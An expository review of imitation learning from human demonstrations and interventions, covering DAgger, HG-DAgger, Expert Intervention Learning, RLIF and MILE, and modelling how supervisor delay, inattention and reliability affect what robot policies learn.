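# Human Attention, Confidence and Uncertainty in Systems That Learn from Demonstrations and Interventions

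## Learning from a person who watches and takes over

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by copying a person who already has it. The person, here called the teacher, steers a car or guides a robot arm by remote control while the system records its sensor readings and the teacher's actions. A training program then uses these records to fit a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. The policy is now almost always a neural network. Engineers use imitation learning when nobody can write the rule by hand and learning by trial and error would wreck the equipment.

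Often, after giving demonstrations, the teacher watches the policy run and takes control when it goes wrong to show what it should have done. The takeover and the actions the teacher then performs together form an intervention, which the system trains on just as it does the demonstrations. Learning this way depends on the teacher looking at the right moment and knowing what to do. People look away, hesitate and misjudge, and the standard methods do not model any of this.

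### Why copies drift

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) describe it as ordinary supervised learning, in which the policy learns from pairs of observation and action in the demonstrations to give a high probability to the action the demonstrator chose.

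A policy's actions determine what it observes next, so its errors can compound. For example, a robot arm has to carry a plug across a table to a socket, and every demonstration follows roughly the same path. If the policy makes a slight error that puts the arm a centimetre to the left, where no demonstration went, the policy's output there is close to guesswork and its next error is likely to be larger.

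Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify this compounding of errors. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a run of T steps. If errors did not lead to further errors, the total would be only Tε. With 500 steps and one error in a thousand, compounding could raise the total from half a mistake to 250. This is a worst case, but in some problems the extra mistakes do grow with the square of T. In continuous control the growth can be exponential, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Most current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, a "chunk", from each observation, which Lazzati and colleagues found reduces compounding error.

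The 2010 paper proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, as a remedy. The current policy runs, the teacher says what they would have done in each state it reached, and a new policy is trained on these answers together with all the earlier data. The cycle then repeats. In early rounds, the teacher's action may replace the policy's at random moments, with a probability that shrinks as training goes on. The policy thus learns what to do in the states its own errors lead to. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies does worse than the teacher by only about uTε over a task of T steps. Here ε is the error rate in the states the policies themselves visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the teacher acts from then on. As long as mistakes are recoverable, the gap grows linearly with T. The proof assumes that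 the teacher answers correctly in every state visited.

### HG-DAgger step by step

A computer program can supply such answers all day. A person finds it harder, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019), in *HG-DAgger*, pointed out. Someone who names actions without controlling the machine gets no feedback on them, and someone whose control flickers on and off feels a lag in the machine and starts to adapt to it. Their version, human-gated DAgger, hands the switch to the person:

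1. Train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Let it run while the teacher watches.
3. When the teacher judges the state unsafe, the teacher takes control, steers back to safety and hands control back.
4. Add the teacher's actions from that stretch, and only those, to the training data.
5. Log how uncertain the policy was at the moment of takeover.
6. After several runs, retrain on all the data and start again.
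7. At the end, compute a safety threshold from the log.

Steps 2 and 3 fit in one line. Write x for the full state of the world and o for the part the policy can observe. Let H(x) be the teacher's action, Nᵢ(o) the action of the policy in training round i, and P the set of states the teacher judges safe. The gate g(x) equals 0 inside P and 1 outside it, and the machine executes

g(x) · H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · Nᵢ(o).

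The uncertainty estimate in step 5 comes from an ensemble, several neural networks that learn the same task. Their outputs differ more where training data are scarce. The "doubt" is √(v₁² + v₂² + …), where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the networks' outputs for each component of the action, such as steering angle and speed. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the logged values. Kelly and colleagues dropped the values from earlier takeovers because the policies from the first rounds are least like the final one. A state counts as safe if the policy's doubt there is no greater than τ.

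They tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The drives were short, and they treated the result as no more than encouraging. Their simulations give better evidence for the threshold. Policies that started from states with doubt above τ collided 12 times as often, and left the road 20 times as often, as those that started below it. So the moments when an expert driver takes over do carry information about danger. The experiment did not vary how closely the driver was watching.

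### The same takeover, two seconds late

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran their robot at 20 commands a second in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. Suppose the arm with the plug runs at the same rate and, three seconds into a run, starts to slide left at 4 centimetres a second. The supervisor takes over at five seconds, when the gripper is 8 centimetres off the path, and steers it back.

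HG-DAgger's training data now include the steering that began at 8 centimetres, but nothing from the forty commands before it, because the policy was in control. The teacher could have stepped in during those forty steps and did not. The policy therefore gets examples of returning from far off the path, but none of staying on it at the spot where the slide began. (The return movement does cross the strip beside the path, but further along towards the socket, and whether those examples help at the earlier spot depends on how the network generalises.) *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives a driving example. If the expert takes over just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees, but may keep veering off course until an earlier intervention shows how to prevent that.

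Late rescues also add recovery movements to the training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that the larger the share of these movements, the more likely the policy is to make them when there is nothing to recover from. They showed operators a preview of the robot's planned motion so that corrections could start before the error. Policies trained on those corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements.

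Late takeovers can also set the safety threshold τ too high if the policy's doubt rises during the drift, which it does not always do. Suppose doubt is 0.1 when the drift begins and 0.3 by the takeover. If the late entries in the log all look like this, τ is set to 0.3 and the first part of every such drift counts as safe. When Kelly and colleagues tripled τ on their risk maps of the road, dangerous regions appeared as safe.

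HG-DAgger discards the steps where the person does not intervene, but Expert Intervention Learning, a later human-gated method, trains on them. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), it counts states without an intervention as good and reinforces them, while the bad states begin shortly before the takeover, to allow for reaction time. If that allowance is half a second, ten of the forty steps count as bad, and the other thirty, a second and a half of steady drift, are used as examples of good behaviour.

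Two seconds is a realistic takeover delay. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers to resume control in non-critical conditions, where nothing hurried them. Some interfaces add a delay by design. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), control of a robot hand passes gradually from the policy's last command to the operator's over two seconds, so that the fingers do not jerk. In driving, a much shorter delay can matter. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that a delay of 0.3 seconds raised the collision rate from 11.1% to 28.0% in a test with an automatic takeover trigger.

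### Five claims about the teacher

What the late supervisor violates is the attentive-expert assumption. It is really five claims, and each has its place in the formulas above.

| Claim | Where it sits in HG-DAgger | How the arm's supervisor might break it |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher always watches | g has a value at every step and no input for attention | Reads a message as the slide begins |
| The teacher notices errors at once | g depends on the present state, not on one two seconds old | Watches, but cannot see a 1 cm error from the chair |
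| The teacher steps in when, and only when, needed | τ treats takeovers as the edge of danger | Sees the slide and waits to find out whether the arm recovers |
| The teacher corrects well | Every H(x) enters the data as the right answer | Overshoots the path on the way back |
| The teacher does not change over time | N carries a round number; g and H carry none | Steps in at 1 cm in the first hour and at 5 cm in the third |

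Kelly and colleagues define the safe set P as whatever the teacher judges safe, so the gate matches the teacher's judgment by definition. The claim in the third row therefore matters only later, when the takeovers are used to measure real risk.

Any of the first three failures can leave the same record of forty steps without intervention, followed by a takeover. The log alone doesn't show whether the supervisor was distracted or patient, although the two call for different remedies. A method can also give up one claim and keep others. Zhu and colleagues drop the second claim and expect the fifth to fail as well, since people come to trust an improving policy and let small errors pass. They still assume that the expert acts optimally once in control.

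Designers have practical reasons for the assumption. It keeps the mathematics simple, because nobody has to model the person if the gate depends on the state alone. Otherwise, a step without an intervention could mean either that the policy was doing fine or that the teacher missed something, and the learner needs a probability for each. The hardware stays simple too, because the switch and the controls already supply everything the algorithm uses, whereas checking whether the supervisor was looking would take an eye tracker or a similar device. Short sessions can also yield enough data to improve a policy. With five correction episodes per condition, the method used by Jiang and colleagues reached a mean success rate of 70.3% with one type of policy, against 44.0% for HG-DAgger. However, so few episodes could hardly show how one supervisor's reaction time varies over an afternoon.

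### Three things called confidence

It might seem that a measure of confidence would repair some of this, but the literature uses the word for three different quantities.

One kind of confidence is the supervisor's, such as how sure they are that steering left was correct. This is called stated confidence when the supervisor reports it. HG-DAgger does not collect it, so hesitant and certain corrections have equal weight in the data.

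The learner's confidence is calculated, for example from an ensemble's uncertainty, and measures how familiar a state is to the policy. It can be high when the policy is about to fail. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated drive in which the car in front swerves and the human expert intervenes, but the ensemble's uncertainty gives no warning. Later in the example, the uncertainty measure triggers a request for help on a curve that the expert thinks the policy can handle.

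"Confidence" can also refer to a number that rates how good a demonstration is. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, call this number a "confidence score" and use it to learn from demonstrations of mixed quality. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021), the system works out the score while it trains the policy, so no person has expressed any confidence. "Quality score" is the clearer name, because the arm's supervisor could be entirely sure of a correction that deserves a low score for coming two seconds late.

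### An early objection, and a method still in use

In a footnote to the HG-DAgger paper, Michael Kelly and colleagues ruled the method out for settings where the expert cannot spot and react to danger quickly. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Jonathan Kelly (2020) objected more generally that someone has to watch without pause and react in time, despite ordinary human delay, through a number of runs that nobody can state in advance. Psychologists' experiments on vigilance test whether people can do this. Ablett and colleagues also noted that intervention-based learning is not, strictly speaking, DAgger, since the teacher gives answers only around the failures they foresee. DAgger's guarantee therefore does not simply carry over, because the proof relies on data that is missing when the teacher is silent.

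In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) added that people are unreliable judges of when a robot needs help, and that one person cannot watch a whole fleet. They favoured robot-gated control, in which the system decides when to call the person. The person no longer has to watch constantly, but the system still depends on them to make a good correction when called.

Human-gated learning is still used despite these objections. Jiang and colleagues (2026) treated HG-DAgger as the baseline to beat, and *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for tabletop robots, was trained with HG-DAgger in its final stage. For a task with lettered blocks, the team combined 500 demonstrations with 200 correction episodes. They kept only the parts of the correction episodes where a human was in control, as HG-DAgger did in 2019. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential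 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* makes a theoretical case that such repeated interaction is unnecessary, because adding noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions during demonstrations already supplies the examples of recovery a policy needs.

The Meituan team's Rollback procedure lets a supervisor who takes over late still correct the earlier mistake. The operator pauses the robot near failure, picks an earlier moment from the recording, sends the robot back to it and corrects from there. The arm's supervisor could return to the three-second mark and demonstrate the correction that the late takeover missed. Rollback suits movements that can be undone, unlike those of a car in traffic, and the operator still has to notice the error and judge when it began. On inserting a network cable, a training method that also used the replaced segments as negative examples reached 70% success and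 beat HG-DAgger. Both methods learned from the same Rollback recordings, so the comparison does not measure how much rewinding contributed.

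## Mathematical models of when a person steps in

HG-DAgger takes the teacher's judgement of what is unsafe as given, which is enough for copying the corrections. But a program that also learns from the timing of takeovers, or from the periods when the teacher leaves the policy alone, needs a model of how likely the teacher is to take over when the policy does well and when it does badly.

Most models of when a person steps in start from the action value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and behaving in a given way afterwards. If the teacher's action has a value of 5 and the robot's action in the same state has a value of 3, the value gap is 2. The models differ in how they predict a takeover from this gap, and therefore in what a program can infer when the person does not take over.

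### Silence as approval

The simplest model assumes that the teacher regards some combinations of state and action as good enough. While the robot stays within this set, the teacher leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it goes outside the set, the teacher takes over and steers it back. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) built Expert Intervention Learning on this model.

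If people really behave like this, every step of a run comes with a label. The program fits a score C(s, a) to these labels, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. (The paper calls the score Q, but it measures cost, so high is bad, and it need not equal a sum of future rewards.) With a threshold B, which Spencer and colleagues set to zero, the constraints are:

- C(s, a) ≤ B for every silent step, apart from the last few before a takeover
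- C(s, a) > B for those last few steps
- C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for every alternative a′, where a is the action the teacher took while in control

Training penalises each violation by its size. A silent step with a score of 0.4 receives a penalty of 0.4, and so does a step just before a takeover with a score of −0.4.

HG-DAgger uses only the third constraint. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small counterexample where this fails. A robot can turn left, which leads to a bad junction where the teacher always takes over, or right, which avoids the junction. HG-DAgger's data cover only what to do at the junction, so a policy that always turns left and then copies the rescue perfectly has no error left to correct, and the teacher has to keep rescuing it.

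They also proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the learned policies satisfies the constraints almost as well as any single score function could, in the states that policy itself visits. This holds even if the teacher has only a stop button. However, the theorem covers only how well the program fits the labels, including any wrong labels that result when the teacher is silent because they are looking elsewhere.

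In the main test, a human driver taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn. The car stopped colliding after 223 samples of human control with HG-DAgger and 311 with Expert Intervention Learning. With behavioural cloning, it still collided after 1,680. But the HG-DAgger car weaved, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of steering jerkiness, against 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. On the real car, then, using the silent steps made the driving smoother but did not save the driver time, although in simulation Expert Intervention Learning needed the least data of any method tested.

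Spencer and colleagues counted the 15 steps before a takeover as bad, which is about three metres of driving. They chose 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead and this was much longer than the driver's reaction time. They wrote that a poor choice of this number makes the method's performance decline gradually towards that of HG-DAgger. Experiments with delayed simulated teachers can test this claim.

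Spencer and colleagues varied the strictness of a simulated teacher and got the best results between the extremes. A very strict teacher took over so early that the policy never reached the states it needed to learn about, and a very lax one hardly corrected anything. In a racing game, they used a neural network as the teacher, and it often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned fast at first and then stopped improving. They took this as a sign of how a novice supervisor might affect the system, and conceded that "supervision still requires alertness".

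### A takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the labels and the 15-step window. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. In its method, called reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, the step just before a takeover earns a reward of −1 and every other step earns 0. To maximise the total, the policy has to act so that nobody steps in.

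The teacher's corrections still enter the data, but the policy does not have to imitate them. Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right about the danger, but slamming on the brakes is the wrong behavior for the car to learn.

Reinforcement learning also applies part of the penalty for a takeover to the steps that led up to it. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay. Forty steps before a takeover that is certain to happen, the penalty still counts for 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, of its full value. In the earlier example of the robot arm with the plug, the start of the slide would therefore receive a low value even though the supervisor reacted two seconds late, if such slides reliably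 end in a takeover.

For their simulations Luo and colleagues needed an artificial teacher, and they gave it this rule:

P(takeover) = β if Q_ref(s, teacher's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

They set β close to 1, such as 0.95. The margin δ is the teacher's tolerance. In practice they used a relative margin, so that a takeover became likely once the robot's action was worth less than 97% of the teacher's. The teacher judges actions with the value function Q_ref, which is separate from the policy the teacher uses to steer. For example, a person may see that a robot hand is about to drop a pen but be unable to hold the pen with it by remote control.

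The theory builds on this separation. Let V* be the expected total reward of the best possible policy, V_exp that of the teacher's own steering, and V_ref that of the policy that corresponds to the teacher's judgement. The learned policy then falls short of V* by at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the share of states in which the learned policy acts differently from the teacher's steering or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. For illustration, take a tolerance of 0.5, disagreement in a fifth of states and γ = 0.99. The last term is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, on a scale where a perfect policy could earn at most 100. For DAgger the same analysis leaves only V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. A clumsy teacher with good judgement can thus, in theory, train a policy much better than their own driving, which DAgger's bound does not offer.

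These are upper limits on the loss, so a smaller limit for RLIF does not prove that its loss is smaller in every case. The theorem also assumes that the program has found the best policy for the takeover reward, that β exceeds one half, and that the teacher would approve of both the reference policy and the teacher's own steering.

The simulations support the theory as long as whoever judges when to take over does it well. On a simulated two-legged walker, where 100 is the score of a reference expert, an RLIF policy scored 103 after training with a teacher who steered at only about 20% of that level, while HG-DAgger scored 12 with the same teacher. RLIF scored only 19 when takeovers came at random moments, so the gain came from the timing. With a strong teacher, random takeovers did almost as well as well-timed ones (107 against 109), presumably because good corrections are useful whenever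 they come.

Luo and colleagues then worsened the teacher's judgement of when to step in, while keeping the same weak steering. The score fell from 103 to 67 with a mediocre value function and to 34 with a poor one. RLIF therefore still needs a teacher who reliably judges when to step in, though the teacher's corrections need not be skilful.

Luo and colleagues wrote that their rule may not fully represent real people, so they also had a human operator supervise a robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It reached a 95% success rate at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds. These results show that a robot can learn from an attentive person's takeovers, but they do not show that people follow the rule.

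A system trained to avoid takeovers may not learn to do the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a lunar lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, criticize RLIF for treating each takeover as an exact label. They showed two operators 100 videos of failing robots, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks shifted by over a third of a second between viewings. For one of them, 13% shifted by more than 3.3 seconds. The videos were the same each time, so a fixed line between good and bad states cannot explain the differences.

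### A person who predicts the robot

In the RLIF rule, the simulated teacher compares its own action with the one the robot is about to take. A human supervisor usually cannot see the robot's next action and has to guess it. *MILE* (Model-based Intervention Learning; Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes this guess in its formula for when a person steps in.

The person has an action in mind, the one they would take if they had control. Better actions are more likely to come to mind, but the best one is not certain to. Korkmaz and Bıyık give each action the probability

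π_h(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′.

The person also has a mental model of the robot, π̂, which assigns a probability to each action the robot might take next. The value they expect if they leave the robot alone is Σ π̂(a′ | s) Q(s, a′). Stepping in takes effort, c. A person who compared these values without error would therefore take over whenever the value of their own action exceeded the expected value of the robot's by more than c.

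Nobody judges values exactly, however. Suppose that a random error with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1 distorts the perceived gap. The chance that the gap plus the error exceeds c is then Φ(gap − c), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z. Statisticians call this a probit model. The last step averages over the actions the person might have in mind:

P(takeover | s) = Σ π_h(a | s) · Φ( Q(s, a) − Σ π̂(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) − c ).

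Korkmaz and Bıyık explain the terms with a household robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. As an invented numerical example, suppose a safe movement is worth 5 and the person would certainly choose it, while knocking over a glass jar is worth 0 and knocking over a plastic one is worth 4. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot will hit the jar, and the cost c is 1. With the glass jar, the robot's expected value is 4, the gap is 1, and the probability of a takeover is Φ(0), or 50%. With the plastic jar, the gap falls to 0.2 and the probability to Φ(−0.8), about 21%. If the person trusts the robot less and thinks it has a 60% chance of hitting the glass jar, the gap is 3 and the probability is about 98%.

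This calculation does not include the action the robot has actually planned, so a person will let a bad policy continue if they trust it and interrupt a good one if they don't. Jiang and colleagues use a headset to display the robot's planned path in the workspace, which in effect replaces much of the person's mental model with the plan itself.

The stakes matter too, though not every learned rule accounts for them. Cai and colleagues' system learns to predict takeovers from states where people have taken over before. Within those states, its training labels depend on how far the robot's action is from the person's, regardless of the consequences of that difference.

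#### Training both networks

The formula needs Q, which the robot does not know. Korkmaz and Bıyık get rid of it by taking logarithms. Because the denominator in π_h is the same for every action in a state,

ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Differences in log-probability can therefore replace value gaps, so the formula depends only on two policies and c. One neural network represents the person's policy, and the robot will eventually run this same network. A second represents the mental model.

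For each step in the log, the program computes the takeover probability p and applies a penalty of −ln p if the person was in control or −ln(1 − p) if not. This penalty adjusts both the policy and the mental model. A second penalty, −ln of the probability that the policy gives to the person's actual correction, adjusts only the policy. The two penalties have equal weight. When the robot has only a few discrete actions, a single penalty replaces both, with "no takeover" as one more action to predict. After training, the program discards the mental model.

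The policy therefore also learns from steps where the person does not intervene. Training makes such a silent step more probable by narrowing the gap between what the policy prefers and what the person is assumed to have expected the robot to do. Training on a takeover widens that gap. Unlike in Expert Intervention Learning, the effect of a silent step varies in size, because training has little to adjust when p, the probability of a takeover, is already small.

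#### Tests in simulation, on a robot and with ten people

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on a lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks. Each policy trained on 15 runs with takeovers in under 30% of steps, and the competing methods received the same number of interventions. MILE came first or tied for first on all four tasks. In a longer test on two of the tasks, it matched its teacher's success rate within ten rounds and then surpassed it, while most of the other methods fell short.

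The simulated teacher in these tests, however, followed MILE's own takeover formula, so MILE's assumptions about the person were exactly true, which they would not be outside the simulation. RLIF was also at a disadvantage with so few runs because it normally learns from a lot of trial and error. Korkmaz and Bıyık themselves suggest this as a reason for its poor results.

The robot test used a real arm and a real person. The task was to put an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The first policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not do it. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the competing imitation methods, including HG-DAgger, had barely improved.

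Ten people aged 20 to 28 then supervised the same task in a test of how well MILE's formula predicts real takeovers. They first watched three runs to learn what the robot could do. They then supervised five runs in the first part of the test and ten in the second, taking over whenever they liked. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, so always predicting no intervention would have been right about 60–70% of the time. MILE's formula predicted takeovers better than that, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier data without a model of the person. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

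This is the only one of the three models that its inventors compared directly with several people's takeover decisions. The comparison supports the formula as a predictor over fifteen short runs of one task, but it does not show that the formula's terms correspond to anything in the supervisor's head. In particular, c looks more like a parameter tuned for each task than a measure of effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it to 3 for the lander and 150 for a button-pressing task, and adjusted the spread of the bell curve along with it, from 1 to 200. For the octagonal block, they set c to 70 and the spread to 100. With those settings, the formula gives a probability of Φ(−0.7), about 24%, that a person will take control even if they expect the robot to do exactly as well as they would.

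Korkmaz and Bıyık name two limits of their work. They assume that people have an accurate mental model of the robot, and their formula uses only the current state, whereas a person may let the robot fail in some recoverable way before taking control. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found this behaviour among people supervising an exploring robot. One experienced participant said they gave the robot "enough time" to explore, then stepped in because it navigated inefficiently. A rule under which small errors add up until they pass a limit would fit this behaviour better. So would the model in *Q-OIL*, by Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in which people step in when the robot stops making progress.

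### Inattention and patience

None of the three models accounts for a person looking away. In Expert Intervention Learning, the teacher reacts as soon as the robot leaves the good region. In MILE, the probability of a takeover approaches 100% as the gap grows, however distracted the person may be. RLIF's simulated teacher misses 5% of bad actions when β is 0.95, but β also sets how often it interrupts acceptable ones, which is 5% as well. Each step is drawn independently, so in a stretch of five bad actions the teacher would miss all five only about once in three million times.

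Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, has a standard way to represent inattention. In a typical experiment a person reports whether they noticed a faint signal. Stronger signals get more correct reports, but the curve levels off below 100%, because now and then the person's mind is elsewhere. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual formula as

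ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x),

where x is the strength of the signal, F is an S-shaped curve such as Φ, γ is the rate of lucky guesses (not the discount factor in RLIF) and λ is the lapse rate. In yes-or-no tasks γ is zero. Takeovers resemble these, since a supervisor who isn't looking does not grab the controls by luck. With the value gap as the signal, the formula becomes

p = (1 − lapse) × Φ(value gap − tolerance).

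Greater tolerance shifts the curve to the right, so the robot has to do worse before the person acts. A lapse rate lowers the curve's upper limit, as *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains, so even the worst error does not guarantee a takeover.

The first effect is easy to mistake for the second, as an invented example shows. A distracted supervisor has a tolerance of 1 and a lapse rate of 0.3. A patient supervisor has a tolerance of 1.39 and never looks away. A third also never looks away but judges value gaps poorly, with a tolerance of 1.9 and a bell curve 2.3 times as wide. The table gives the takeover probabilities for all three.

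| Value gap | Distracted | Patient | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

At a gap of 1, the distracted supervisor would be impossible to distinguish from the patient one with any amount of data. At a gap of 3, the patient supervisor has a 58% chance of catching all of ten separate errors, while the distracted one has a 2% chance. Inattention can therefore be distinguished from tolerance only when the robot makes serious errors, which are rare under supervision and become rarer as the robot improves.

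The poor judge behaves like the distracted supervisor at gaps of both 1 and 3. They can be told apart only at larger gaps or by the poor judge's more frequent needless takeovers. Psychophysicists face a similar problem, because mistakes on the easiest signals in an experiment can come from lapses, but also from poor perception or too narrow a range of signals. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts errors as lapses only if they remain once the curve has flattened out.

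If a model without a lapse rate is fitted to a distracted person, its other parameters have to account for the missed errors. In MILE's formula, c can do this, and the fit would then describe the distracted supervisor as someone with a higher threshold, who would miss different errors. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* similarly recommends leaving the lapse rate free, because isolated lapses otherwise bias the other estimates. That paper let the rate vary between 0 and 0.1, wider than an earlier recommendation of 0 to 0.06, to allow for inattention in elderly people and neurological patients. A lapse rate of 0.3 is far above this range, but those figures come from experiments in which people are prompted for an answer on every trial, while a robot's supervisor is not prompted.

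The lapse rate may not be a fixed trait either. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives it from the idea that attention takes effort, so people attend more closely when more is at stake. In a simulated experiment based on this theory, the lapse rate at one end of the curve fell from 0.21 to 0.01 as incentives rose. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* instead attributes lapses to trying out the alternative answer. If either explanation is right, a lapse rate measured in one task may not apply to another.

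The formula gives the probability for a single moment. Applying it independently to each command would be a mistake, because a person who is reading a message is still reading it a twentieth of a second later. If a simulator drew lapses independently at each command with a rate of 0.3, it would almost never produce forty misses in a row, but a person who glances at a phone for two seconds misses forty commands in a row. A realistic simulated teacher therefore needs a state of attention that persists across commands.

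### How much a silent moment reveals

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an observation given its cause into the probability of the cause given the observation, so it can be used to calculate how a teacher's inattention affects the evidence. In another invented example, one in five of the robot's actions is bad. An attentive teacher stops 95% of the bad actions and mistakenly stops 2% of the good ones.

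Out of 1,000 actions, 200 are bad and 800 are good. If the teacher always pays attention, 10 bad actions and 784 good ones pass in silence. The chance that a silently accepted action is bad is then 10 / 794, or 1.3%, so treating silence as approval is nearly right.

If the teacher attends only 60% of the time, regardless of what the robot does, they stop 114 of the bad actions and about 10 of the good ones. The other 86 bad and 790 good actions are silently accepted, so the chance that an accepted action is bad rises to 86 / 876, or 9.8%, more than seven times as high as before.

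With full attention, 190 of 206 takeovers are justified, and with 60% attention, about 114 of 124 are, which is 92% in both cases. Inattention of this kind therefore makes takeovers rarer but no less accurate. Only inferences from the steps without a takeover become less reliable. HG-DAgger discards these steps, so it loses data but learns nothing false from them.

Expert Intervention Learning is more vulnerable to missed actions. Its training data labels the 86 missed actions as good enough, except those in the short window before a takeover, and labels 114 similar actions as bad. Under MILE, the same 86 would count as evidence that the person saw little to gain from stepping in.

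RLIF tolerates inattention better than its theorem suggests. A bad action now leads to a takeover 57% of the time and a good one 1.2% of the time, so good actions earn more reward, and the policy needs more data but not a different goal. Good actions still earn more even at 40% attention, where a bad action leads to a takeover only 38% of the time and the condition on β fails. The penalties become misleading when attention depends on the state. If a supervisor watches closely near the socket but less closely while the arm crosses the table, they penalize the same mistake less often during the crossing, and the policy can reduce its penalties by making its mistakes there.

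The 9.8% figure averages two cases. If the teacher is paying attention and stays silent, the action has a 1.3% chance of being bad. If the teacher is not paying attention, the chance is 20%, the same as before anyone observed the teacher. In the example, the teacher is not paying attention during 46% of the actions they are silent about. A program that could identify those actions could ignore the teacher's silence about them.

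## Mathematical models of how far a person's answers can be trusted

Instead of waiting for a takeover, a learning system can ask the teacher which of two movements is better, whether an action was right, or what to do in an unfamiliar state. An answer is easier to interpret than silence, but it can be wrong, so the system has to decide how much weight to give it. Most models represent the teacher's reliability with a single number.

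### The Boltzmann rule

The most common model of choice is the Boltzmann rule, which MILE applies to the action a supervisor has in mind. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, write it as follows for a teacher who compares two options, i and j:

P(teacher picks i) = exp(βU(i)) / [exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))].

U(i) is the value of option i, and β is the rationality coefficient (unrelated to the β in RLIF's takeover rule). At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows, mistakes become vanishingly rare. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top shows that only the coefficient times the value gap matters:

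P(teacher picks the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)).

Suppose the arm's supervisor compares two paths to the socket, one worth 5 and the other 3. With β = 1, the rule predicts that they will pick the better path 88% of the time. If the second path were worth 4.5, that would fall to 62%. People do make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and Freedman and colleagues think this probably explains why the rule works well in practice.

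The rule also covers other kinds of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, apply it to demonstrations, where the person chooses an action at every step, and to emergency stops. In their model of stops, the person sees the robot's planned path and picks a time t to stop the robot, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward collected up to t). Letting the run finish is one of the options, so someone who was looking elsewhere counts as having chosen to let the robot carry on.

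### Reliability and the scale of value

If a teacher picks the better path 88% of the time, the coefficient could be 1 and the gap in value between the paths 2, or the coefficient could be 2 and the gap 1. Asking about more pairs doesn't help, because doubling every value and halving the coefficient leaves every probability unchanged. Answers alone therefore can't distinguish a careful teacher with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Response times may help, since people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference.

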